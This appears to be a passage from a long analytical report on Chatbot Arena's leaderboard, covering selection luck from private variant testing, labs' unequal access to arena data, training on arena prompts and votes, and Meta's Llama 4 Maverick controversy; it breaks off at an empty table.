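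If the errors follow a bell curve, the best score among identical copies will exceed the true score by an average of 0.56 standard errors for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. A lab that tested 27 identical copies with 3,000 votes each could expect its best score to be about 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum Arena now accepts, the standard error rises to 11 points and the expected excess to 22.

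A 13-point difference corresponds to winning 52% of battles, which no user would notice, but it can move a model several places in the ranking. On Arena's text board in late November 2026, three models ranked seventh to ninth scored 1503, and 13 more points would have put any of them third. In March 2026, according to figures from Hays and colleagues, about 56 points separated first place from twentieth, so 13 points gained by luck would have covered nearly a quarter of that gap.

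### The simulation and the live tests

Singh and colleagues simulated a lab whose variants have an average true score of 1200. They generated battles for up to 50 variants, fitted scores with the Bradley-Terry model, and recorded the best score each time. In the latest version of the paper, the best of 20 variants scores about 50 points higher than a single variant. A summary box in the same version still lists a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants, which is apparently left over from an earlier simulation. The paper's description of the simulation supports the lower figure.

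Even 50 points is far more than luck could produce with thousands of votes. The best of 20 variants scores on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies that the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 27. Voting noise alone, with 3,000 votes, would give a standard deviation of only about 6. Nearly all of the simulated gain therefore comes from the assumption about how much the variants really differ.

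The researchers also tried the practice on Arena. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that answers questions about images, without telling Arena they were identical. They also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were finalists in Cohere's internal tests, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The intervals in the table have the widths reported in the paper.

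| Test | Higher score | Lower score | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 9 |

The 17-point difference between the identical copies is consistent with chance. Intervals of this width imply a standard error of about 11 points, so two scores for the same model will differ by about 12 points on average. The result does show that the same model can score above or below four competitors by chance. However, the average gain from submitting a second copy and taking the better score is only about 6 points, half the average difference between the two scores.

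The two versions of the 32B model probably did differ in quality. Their scores are 38 points apart, about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, and equally good models would differ by at least that much only about 3% of the time. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of what they obtained. If they picked this pair from a larger set, the gap is weaker evidence of a real difference.

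### Arena's reply

Arena rejected the simulated gain. Its note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the original version drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width, without fitting them to any battles, and that the width alone determined the result. Arena ran its own simulation, which started from real data from the site and entered the same model many times. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes for each, the best score was about 11 points too high.

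The note also gives a rule for how luck grows. With M variants and n battles each, the excess is roughly

C √(log M / n)

for some constant C. Four times as many votes will halve it. Extra variants matter much less, since going from 25 to 50 raises the excess by only about a tenth. Arena adds that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and because nobody selected the model on those fresh votes, they gradually wash the luck out.

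Arena treats variants that really differ as a separate matter. In its note, Arena argues that the simulation confuses random error with real differences between models, and says that finding the best model is "part of a benchmark's job". In its longer reply, Arena maintains that any sizable gain must come from a substantially better model.

Arena defends its policy as fair, saying that any lab may test as many variants as capacity allows and that big labs test more because they build more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It also denies that its policy was unstated, because its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024.

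That last answer is only partly convincing. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all labs may test several variants at once, so the earlier rules evidently did not say this. Singh and colleagues infer from the absence of academic labs that only certain companies knew of the option. But academic groups seldom have a dozen finished models to compare, so their absence is weak evidence. Cohere's nine tests show that a company could test privately if it asked, but not that every company knew to ask. Cohere says it had not tested any models privately before this study.

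In an appendix to the latest version of the paper, Singh and colleagues effectively give Cohere's answer on luck, and it agrees with Arena's. They calculate that luck raises the best score among N identical variants by the standard error times √(2 ln N), which is Arena's rule with the constant filled in. For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, they get 17.7 points. The formula gives an upper bound, and the exact average is about 14 points, which is too close to Arena's 11 for the difference to matter.

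The appendix then covers variants with different true scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing 50 variants at about 56 points (the exact average is nearer 47), and they note that most of it remains however many votes come in. In slides prepared for the NeurIPS conference, Singh, Nan and colleagues repeat the general charge that labs can raise their scores by withdrawing variants that do badly.

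### Separating luck from real differences

Take a lab with 27 variants, each with 3,000 votes, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The measured scores vary for two reasons, so their standard deviation is a little larger,

√(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21.

The best measured score will then be about 2.00 × 21, or 42 points, above the average variant. Real differences between variants account for about 400 of the total variance of 440, or 91%, so on average 91% of the winner's lead is real. About 38 of the 42 points therefore reflect a real preference among Arena's voters, and about 4 are luck. If the lab released this variant and voters kept judging it for years, its score should fall by about 4 points.

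The same calculation for other numbers of variants, again with 3,000 votes each, gives the following averages.

| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical (luck only) | Gain if true scores spread by 20 points | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

Luck alone decides the winner among identical copies of a model, but it matters less when the variants differ, because most of the winner's lead then usually reflects better performance. Arena's position is therefore stronger than its own figure of 11 points suggests, at least for labs whose variants are not near-copies.

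It also makes "bias" a poor word for the larger part of the gain. Singh and colleagues write that selection bias does not vanish when variants differ, but the 38 points accurately reflect the quality of the model that people will get, as judged by Arena's voters. They would be an overstatement only if someone took the score to describe the lab's typical variant, which hardly anyone needs to know about.

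The remaining complaint is that labs use private testing unequally. Suppose one lab's variants average 1500 and another's average 1520, both with a spread of 20 points. If the weaker lab tests 27 variants and releases the winner, that model's true score will be about 1538. If the stronger lab picks a variant without consulting Arena, it will get 1520 on average. The weaker lab then ranks 18 points higher, and Singh and colleagues simulate a similar reversal. Arena could fairly answer that the weaker lab did release the model its voters like better, and that the other lab was free to run the same tests.

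### Whether the real part is quality

The dispute then depends on whether a variant that does better on Arena is better in general. Arena said in its long reply that testing helps labs find their best models. In an earlier post on X, which The Logic quoted, Arena wrote that testing helps them find "which variant our community likes best". The method does show which variant Arena's voters like best, but it identifies the best model only if their preferences, on the prompts they happen to type, are a good guide to how good a model is elsewhere.

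How much of the winner's real 38-point gain carries over to other uses depends on why the variants' scores differ. A variant's true Arena score can be modeled as the sum of its general quality and its specific appeal to Arena's voters on Arena's prompts. If the two are unrelated and vary equally, half the gain, or 19 points, will carry over. If the variants hardly differ in general quality, almost none will. If the appeal comes at the expense of something else, such as accuracy, the lab may choose a model that is worse for most purposes and still see its score rise by the full 38 points.

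There is some reason to expect a small carry-over, because labs' finalists already perform about equally overall. Any remaining difference between them on Arena is likely to come from something the lab's other tests do not measure. For example, Cohere considered both versions of Aya-Vision-32B strong finalists, but voters put them 38 points apart.

But voters may be picking the variant that explains things better, in which case the lab has learned something valuable that its benchmarks did not measure. When the finalists are nearly equal on benchmarks, Arena votes therefore add information, but it remains unclear whether that information is about quality or surface appeal.

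A lab could test whether its Arena winner also does well elsewhere by giving all its private variants to independent evaluators. Meta could have done this with its 27 variants. No lab has published such a comparison, and only Arena and the labs have the private scores it would require. The tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick suggests that Arena performance can carry over poorly, but Meta deliberately tuned it for Arena's voters, which goes further than choosing among variants.

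### Submitting copies openly

A lab can benefit from luck even without secret testing. Hays and colleagues analyse labs that enter several copies of a model on the public ranking, where everyone can see all the scores. They leave private testing out of their mathematical model. They also assume that all voters share the same tastes and that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, and these assumptions favour Arena's method.

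In Hays and colleagues' analysis, a copy of a model has two effects. It gives the lab another chance at a high rank, because it draws its own random set of votes and may come out ahead of the original. Its battles also slightly change every other model's fitted score, up or down. They prove that this second effect is small when each pair of models has many battles. Copying therefore helps when the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of first place on some board that matters to the lab. It doesn't help a model that is sure to win or has no chance. In simulations fitted to Arena's data, some models rose substantially in rank with just one or a few copies.

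Under their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each lab would rank its own models. Arena would still calculate scores from the votes, but where the votes contradict a lab's ranking, all the models involved would get the lowest score among them.

To see why this removes the advantage, suppose a lab enters a model and a copy, has to name one as better, and names the original. If the original scores 1510 and the copy 1500, the lab's order agrees with the votes, and the original keeps the 1510 it would have had without the copy. If the original scores 1500 and the copy 1510, the order disagrees with the votes and both receive 1500, so the copy's higher score doesn't help the lab. Hays and colleagues prove that a lab can gain very little over entering each of its distinct models once, and that the maximum gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair.

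The rule can penalize honest labs. If a lab misjudges which of its models voters will prefer, the rule lowers the better model's score to that of the worse one. This mistake is easy to make when the finalists are nearly equal. Hays and colleagues found in simulations that the rule still made the overall ranking more accurate, even when labs made some mistakes.

Private testing could also defeat the rule. A lab that has seen the private scores can name the copy that scored highest by luck as its best model, and the votes will support that claim. To prevent this, Arena would have to make labs commit to a ranking of their models before they see any votes, or count only votes cast after the commitment.

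### The winner's curse on other rankings

A ranking overstates how good its top model is even if every lab enters one model and tests nothing in private, because the model at the top of a long list is likely to have been lucky with the tasks as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect on benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks. It uses the term "winner's curse", which comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

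Xu and colleagues use a leaderboard's own results to estimate how much luck inflates the top score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, they drew about 270 problems at random, ranked all 173 entries on those, and measured how much higher the winner scored on them than on all 500. They repeated this 5,000 times and rescaled the average gap to the size of the full set. The two entries tied for first place had solved 79.2% of the problems, and Xu and colleagues estimate that this is 0.9 percentage points too high.

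The estimated overstatement was about as large as the typical rise in the top score. That score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement. Xu and colleagues could not separate the first 13 entries from one another with any confidence. To check the correction, they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks they examined, the correction cut the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

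They did not study Arena, and the method would need changes there, because it assumes that every model attempts the same tasks, while an Arena battle involves only two models. The effect should still be present wherever several scores are close and noisy, as at the top of Arena's text board. But this kind of correction can account only for the models in the ranking. If a listed model was the best of 27, the correction cannot adjust for that, because the other 26 scores are not in the data.

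### Arena's rules on preliminary scores

Arena has changed its rules since the dispute, mostly by adding a label. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to mark a score as provisional if the lab had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. The current policy applies to any model that a lab first tested anonymously, even if it was the only one. The score stays "preliminary" until there are "enough fresh votes", but the policy doesn't say how many that is.

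The number of fresh votes matters if the earlier votes remain in the fit, as the policy's wording suggests, because fresh votes then reduce the effect of luck only gradually. For example, the best of 27 identical copies scores 13 points too high after 3,000 private votes. After 2,000 fresh votes, three-fifths of its votes still come from the private test, and its score is still about 8 points too high. After 27,000 fresh votes, the excess is about one point. Arena is right that the luck disappears eventually, but a launch gets most of its publicity in the first days, when the private votes still have a large effect on the score.

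When the variants really differ, the delay hardly matters, because only about 4 points were due to luck to begin with. Arena could remove those points at release by restarting the vote count from zero, but the interval would be wider for a while.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many a lab may test at once, for instance to three. Arena's policy does neither, and it now states openly that all labs may test several variants before a release. Readers can tell from a preliminary score that the lab tested the model privately, but not whether the model was the only candidate or the best of several dozen.

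## Training on arena prompts and votes

When a lab tests a private variant on Arena, it receives both a score and the conversations, with personal data removed. Under its current policy, Arena shares conversations with labs "to help them improve their models", so labs that train on what Arena's visitors write aren't breaking any rule. Arena and its critics disagree about how evenly Arena distributes the data, and about whether training on it makes a model better in general or only better at winning battles.

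### How a battle becomes training data

The simplest way to use a battle is to fine-tune a model on the battle's prompt and a good answer. The vote can help pick the answer, but a lab with only the prompts can have another model write the answers.

Votes are more useful for training a reward model. The traditional method applies the Bradley-Terry formula to single answers instead of whole models, and adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded votes as probable as possible. A lab that does this with Arena's votes and then trains its chatbot to score well on the reward model is optimising an estimate of the preferences that determine the chatbot's rank.

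Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets a similar result without a separate reward model. It defines the score of answer y to prompt x as

β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen earlier copy, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from that copy. With these scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, training directly makes winning answers more likely relative to losing ones.

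A lab can also benefit from Arena data without training on it directly. Singh and colleagues note that a lab can use Arena's mix of topics to decide how much weight to give its other data, or use a small sample as a pattern for synthetic examples. They calculate that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A lab that noticed this change could add more Russian to its training data.

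Finally, a lab can choose between checkpoints using a benchmark that imitates Arena. The best known is ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* explains that software selects the prompts from large public logs, including Arena's, and a language model judges the answers in place of voters. When LMSYS (2024) introduced the test, a run cost about $25, and the resulting order of models agreed with Arena's 89.1% of the time, allowing for confidence intervals. At that price a lab can test every checkpoint, whereas collecting thousands of human votes for each would be impractical.

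### Published examples

*Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an early project at Microsoft, combined most of these methods. The researchers built a simulated arena in which the language model Llama 3 70B replaced the voters. They explained that most models could not get into the real Arena and that outsiders could obtain at most 10% of its chat data.

The researchers collected 276,000 instructions from open datasets, including one of Arena's, and split them into nine parts, three for each of three training rounds. In each round, their model first competed against stronger models on one part. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 10 twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, because such judges tend to favour one position. Wherever their model lost, the researchers fine-tuned it on the winner's answer. The second part supplied pairs of winning and losing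 answers for DPO, and the third supplied pairs for a reward model and reinforcement learning. The researchers then picked the resulting model that performed best on WizardArena, their own imitation of Arena, and started the next round from it.

Luo and colleagues report that WizardArena's rankings were 98.79% consistent with Arena's on average, and that their model improved in every round. A million simulated battles took nine days on sixteen GPUs, while Arena needed about a year to collect that many. But the improvement on WizardArena is partly circular. Llama 3 both picked the winners for training and scored the test, so a model could improve by learning to give answers that Llama 3 rates highly.

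Nvidia has trained a reward model partly on real Arena votes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its report on a small open model, describes a reward model that reasons about two answers, then scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and compares them on a scale from 1 to 6. Nvidia trained it on its HelpSteer3 preference data, some synthetic safety examples, and the subset of Arena's 140,000 released conversations that it considered suitable for commercial use. The training penalised the reward model for the distance between its scores and the recorded ones, with a larger penalty for answers in the wrong format.

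Nvidia then ran reinforcement learning on the same prompts, so both the arena prompts and the votes influenced the chatbot. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt. To avoid comparing all 120 pairs, Nvidia arranged the answers in a circle and compared each only with the next, which took 16 comparisons. The chatbot soon began to produce much longer reasoning, although the reward model was given only the final answer. Nvidia added a bonus for brevity, and length fell by 30% without any loss of accuracy. Both before and after this stage, Nvidia also trained the chatbot on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming.

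Later Nvidia models continued the practice. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same preference data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds more recent human judgements and applies the reward model throughout reinforcement learning and again in a separate final stage. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes newly collected preference data and an internal chat benchmark for checking the result, so Nvidia had other sources of preferences by October 2026.

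*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, considered Arena's conversations as a source of prompts for its final stage. The answers in those conversations were by far the longest of the three datasets it compared, and its reward model gave high scores to both answers in each pair. The developers instead trained on 75,815 prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF, but still checked the reward on ArenaHard's prompts every five steps during training. *CHARM* (2025) proposes using Arena's scores to calibrate reward models.

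These reports show that arena data enters post-training, but not that labs use it to gain rank, since they would want such data even if Arena published no ranking. The evidence is weaker still for the labs that receive the most data. Singh and colleagues think these labs likely train on it, but they infer this from the labs' access to the data and the value of a high rank.

### Who gets the data

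Singh and colleagues used the number of battles each lab's public models had appeared in to estimate how much arena data the lab could collect. OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. A combined 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose licences carry restrictions, and 8.9% went to 41 fully open-source models. The remaining labs with proprietary models shared about 22%.

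Every prompt goes to two models, so these figures are shares of deliveries. A lab with a fifth of the deliveries could have seen up to two-fifths of all prompts if its models were rarely paired with each other. The estimate also leaves out private variants, so it is probably too low for labs that tested many. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its own share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

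Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its official statistics, and that the critics' figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The objection is fair if the 8.8% figure is taken alone, but the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's own count. Proprietary and open models were about equally numerous, so the average proprietary model received about 1.7 times as much data as the average open one, which is a moderate gap. Some of the open models come from large, wealthy companies such as Meta and Google.

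A lab's access to Arena data also depends on who hosts its model. A lab that serves its own model immediately sees every prompt Arena sends to the model. If someone else hosted the model, its developer had to rely on public releases or ask Arena for up to 20% of the data involving that model. Cohere, which serves its own models, logged 567,319 requests from Arena and received 43,729 battles with votes when it asked for its 20%.

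#### Sampling

How much data a model attracts depends on how often Arena picks it for battles. In the battles that Singh and colleagues scraped, the highest share that any one model from a lab reached in a single day was 34% for both OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small company.

The samples behind these percentages were small. OpenAI's figure comes from 34 appearances of GPT-4.5 in 100 battles on 28 February 2025, a day after the date in the model's name, and Reka's from 5 appearances in 151. The true rate for GPT-4.5 that day could have been from about 25% to 44%. Taking the highest of many noisy daily rates also exaggerates the figures for labs with many models, just as it does with scores. Even so, the tenfold difference between OpenAI and Reka is too large to be explained by chance.

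Under Arena's current rule, public models usually have an equal chance of being selected, but Arena may raise the chance for new and leading ones. Arena has explained that visitors have a better experience when they use the best models, whichever lab made them. This policy is reasonable for a website, but it also gives highly ranked labs more data, which they can use to keep their rank.

Singh and colleagues would prefer a rule that Arena's founders once proposed, which picks pairs according to how much one more battle should reduce uncertainty. For a pair with n battles so far, the probability is proportional to

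√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where v measures how variable the pair's results are. If two pairs are equally variable, one with 100 battles would come up about 31 times as often as one with 1,000. New models would still get plenty of votes, but leading models would lose their extra share once their scores had settled.

#### Retired models and public releases

A lab gets no new data from a model that Arena no longer picks for battles. Singh and colleagues count 205 of 243 public models as silently retired, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They treated a model as retired if it averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. By their figures, retirement affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones. Most of these models were presumably obsolete, and the groups differ much less than the headline number suggests. Singh and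 colleagues' complaint about secrecy was stronger, and Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired from battles.

Retirement can also distort the ranking, because the remaining models receive prompts that the retired ones never received. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues changed the mix of tasks halfway through 2,000 battles. Retiring one model at that point changed the order of the others. However, the simulated models' abilities were very uneven across tasks. One beat the retired model 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how large it is on Arena.

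Arena's promises about sharing data have become less specific. LMArena's former *Chatbot Arena Policy* offered labs up to 20% of the votes from a private test and promised the public every vote behind the ranking from July 2025. The current policy sets no percentage for labs and promises the public only "portions" of the data. Arena has still released a substantial amount. By spring 2025, it had published 1.5 million prompts for open research, and that summer LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced the release of the 140,000 conversations that Nvidia later used.

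The public data, however, is more than a year old. In September 2026, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) described the latest public release as 135,634 votes on 53 models, all from April to July 2025. Outside developers have to work with these prompts, while a lab with models on the site can read this week's.

### The fine-tuning experiment

To test how useful Arena data is for training, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter base model behind Cohere's Command family. They drew 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena battles and the rest from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. They trained each version for 1,300 steps of 128 examples (166,400 in total) without tuning the settings.

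The researchers then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 ArenaHard prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The third column below converts the win rates into differences on the Arena scale to give an idea of their size.

| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Equivalent gap to Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
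| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 point | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, and three-quarters of the gain in percentage points came with the first 30% of arena data. With 500 prompts, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the first increase is far too large to be chance, and the second probably is too. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and raise the possibility of overfitting, learning the peculiarities of the training data at the expense of performance elsewhere.

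Arena replied that the experiment did not measure Arena scores, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a machine judge instead of human votes, and that the 112% figure is therefore not evidence about the real site. Arena is right that the figure does not carry over directly, and there is no reason to expect a model trained this way to gain 204 points on Arena. But Arena's founders had promoted ArenaHard as a cheap way to predict the ranking, and Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between the two. A gain this large on Arena's own prompts would very probably bring some gain with Arena's voters.

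However, that correlation describes ArenaHard's ranking of models that labs had trained in many different ways, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically on arena data. Such a model could learn a style that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. The researchers could have tested this by entering all three versions on Arena as private variants, as they did with Cohere's vision models.

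The claim that the gains do not carry over has weaker support because it rests on MMLU alone. MMLU measures knowledge that a model acquires mostly in pre-training, so a model could become much better at explaining, drafting or following instructions without scoring higher on it. The scores also do not fall steadily as the share of arena data rises. The 30% version lost 2.1 points, while the 70% version lost only 0.6, a difference within the sampling error of a test with about 14,000 questions. Each mix was trained only once, so the larger loss may be due to chance variation between training runs.

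The experiment also lacks a useful comparison, because arena data replaced a collection built around particular skills. Conversations with real users from any other source might have helped just as much. If the arena examples included the answers from the battles, the small model was also learning from much stronger models. Broader tests would have shown whether the model had become better at answering people in general or only at doing well on Arena. These could have included prompts from other chat services, programming tasks that software can check, and blind ratings by people who do not use Arena. The experiment is good evidence that arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, but it does little to show that the benefit is limited to them.

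### Why repeated prompts matter

Arena relies on its visitors asking new questions to prevent memorisation. Singh and colleagues checked this with 197,217 single-turn prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the collection by about 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the December 2024 prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or about 9% including near-copies, so a lab with one month's prompts already has some of the next month's.

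Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* reached a compatible result from 355,575 battles between May and December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts had no close match on any earlier day. Arena used a different measure of similarity and a longer period, so the remaining 25% is not directly comparable with the other figures. Many of the repeats were greetings, which made up 2.1% of the data, or questions meant to trick models, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Others came from visitors who asked one pair of models after another the same question.

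Arena removes some of this repetition before it calculates the ranking. Li, Chiang and Dunlap describe the original method in *Hard Prompts*. It limited each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts to 25 occurrences, which discarded about 8.6% of the votes. This reduces the influence of very common prompts such as "hello", but not of a question that appears ten times a month.

The direct advantage from repeated prompts is probably modest. Suppose a lab trains on December's prompts and raises its win rate from 50% to 60% on the 7.3% that return in January, with no change on the rest. Its overall win rate rises by 0.73 percentage points, or about 5 points on the Arena scale. Users would not notice the difference, but first and second place were only 7 points apart in November 2026. Familiarity with the topics, languages and phrasing of last month's prompts could help more, because it also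 applies to new questions.

ArenaHard is easier to exploit because its prompts stay the same. A lab that tests many checkpoints on it and picks the highest scorer will tend to pick one that was lucky on those 500 prompts. Training data can also contain close copies of the prompts, since they came from Arena. To guard against this, Luo and colleagues removed training instructions that closely resembled the prompts in ArenaHard and several other tests.

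### When training on real requests is overfitting

The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" shows the difference between overfitting and improvement. If a lab trains its model to reply "three", the model will win some battles but still miscount letters in other words. If the lab uses the same failed battles to teach the model to spell a word out before counting, the model gains an ability and its higher rank is deserved. Both methods train on Arena prompts, but they differ in how well the model handles requests that were not in the data.

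By that standard, much training on arena prompts probably counts as improvement. The prompts are real requests, and people who use chatbots elsewhere also want help with code, letters and mathematics. But arena prompts don't fully represent other use. Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents, and Singh and colleagues suggest that its users lean towards developers. They cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. A lab that copies this mix too closely will neglect customers with other needs.

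Training on votes carries a different risk, which fresh prompts do not reduce. If voters often overlook factual errors in confident answers, a reward model trained on their votes will learn to score those answers highly despite the errors, and more votes will only reinforce this. A model trained with that reward model could still do well on entirely new Arena prompts, and so pass the usual test for overfitting. Because the fault would lie in the voters' judgement, only a different judge could reveal it.

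Nvidia is well placed to measure this because it mixes Arena's votes with preferences from other sources. It could train one reward model with the Arena votes and another with the same amount of other preference data in their place, post-train a chatbot on each, and have experts check the answers to requests from outside Arena. If the first chatbot ranked higher on Arena but the experts found more mistakes in its answers, the votes would be the cause of the extra mistakes. If it did better on both tests, critics would have to accept that training on Arena's votes had improved it in useful ways.

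## Llama 4 and whether the ranked model is the released one

In April 2025 Meta advertised an Arena score for a version of Llama 4 that the public could not download. That version and the released one came from the same lab at the same time and shared a name, so comparing them shows fairly directly how post-training to please voters changes a model. The episode also exposed a weakness in Arena's method, because the model Arena scores under a given name may not be the one the public gets.

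### The launch and the week after it

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April and offered two models for download, Scout and the larger Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost as the best in its class, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second, above GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, The Verge Today's repost of a report by The Verge.

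Meta's sentence paired the cost of one model with the score of another. Even at the same price per token, the experimental version would have cost more to use because its answers were longer.

The experimental version's full name on Arena was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and Meta's small print described it as optimised for conversation. People who tried the released model elsewhere could not get it to behave like the one on Arena. *Llama 4*, in the newsletter Interconnects, reported that the difference was drastic even with Meta's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). It also called the words "experimental chat version" in Meta's post "sneaky".

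The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported another explanation for the complaints about quality on 7 April. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and outside services would need several days to run them properly. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that".

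Neither statement explains the Arena score, though both may be true. Arena has no fixed test set with an answer key, so the denial must concern other benchmarks. Badly configured services could have made the released model look worse than it was, but they don't explain why there was a separate experimental version.

Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with prompts, answers and votes, and said it would also rank the released version. Arena wrote that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all sorts of versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

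The released Maverick entered the ranking a few days later in 32nd place. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a post from 11 April giving that rank, and The Decoder found the same rank on 12 April. By the time of Zuckerberg's interview with Patel, it had fallen to 35th. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

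The released Maverick ranked 32nd on Arena but did well on standard tests with answer keys. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on an index of seven such tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point behind GPT-4o, which Arena's voters clearly preferred to it. The 30-place gap between the experimental and released Mavericks therefore need not reflect any difference in knowledge or reasoning. Outsiders never had the experimental version's weights, so they could not run the same tests on it to see whether the tuning had made it worse.

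### What Zuckerberg and LeCun said

Zuckerberg admitted to Patel that his team had tuned a version of Maverick for Arena, which largely settles what Meta had done. He called the released version, which lacked this tuning, "the pure model".

According to Meta's launch post, the released Maverick went through light fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on increasingly hard prompts, then a light round of direct preference optimization to improve the quality of its answers. Meta described the aim as a balance between intelligence and conversational ability. Since the released model had also learned from preferences, Zuckerberg presumably used "pure" to mean that Meta had not tuned it for Arena in particular. The post does not explain how Meta trained the experimental version. Meta may have used Arena's conversations, or a reward model that imitates Arena voters, or picked the highest scorer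 from the 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues counted before the launch.

Patel objected that nobody can compare other labs' models on Zuckerberg's preferred measure, the value people get from Meta AI. Zuckerberg thought Meta might be able to run other models itself, but this would hardly help outsiders. A lab that relies on private data to guide its decisions has less reason to tune a special version for Arena, but its results are also harder to check.

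In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him from the interview as saying that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". By his account, the team got higher scores by entering different versions of the model in different benchmarks. LeCun also said that Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

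LeCun did not lead the Llama 4 team. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* points out that, by his own account, he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a different approach, and he considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He is therefore a senior colleague with a grievance who did not witness the training.

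LeCun's statement adds little to what Zuckerberg had already conceded about Arena. But LeCun spoke of "benchmarks" in the plural, which suggests that Meta also chose versions to suit other tests. The published accounts of the interview do not identify those tests. His claim is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, since a lab can choose a different version for each test without training any version on the test questions.

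### How the two versions' answers differed

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions directly by taking the prompts and the experimental version's answers from the battles that Arena published, and having the public Maverick answer the same prompts. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then decided which answer in each pair showed a given trait more, such as enthusiasm. It could also decide that the two did not differ on that trait.

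The researchers summarise these decisions in a number they call strength. Let r be the share of pairs in which the judge picked a side, and p the share of those picks that went to the experimental version. Then

strength = r(2p − 1) = rp − r(1 − p).

This is the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed the trait more, minus the share in which the released version showed it more. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no consistent difference.

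| Trait | Strength (positive: more in the experimental version) |
|---|---|
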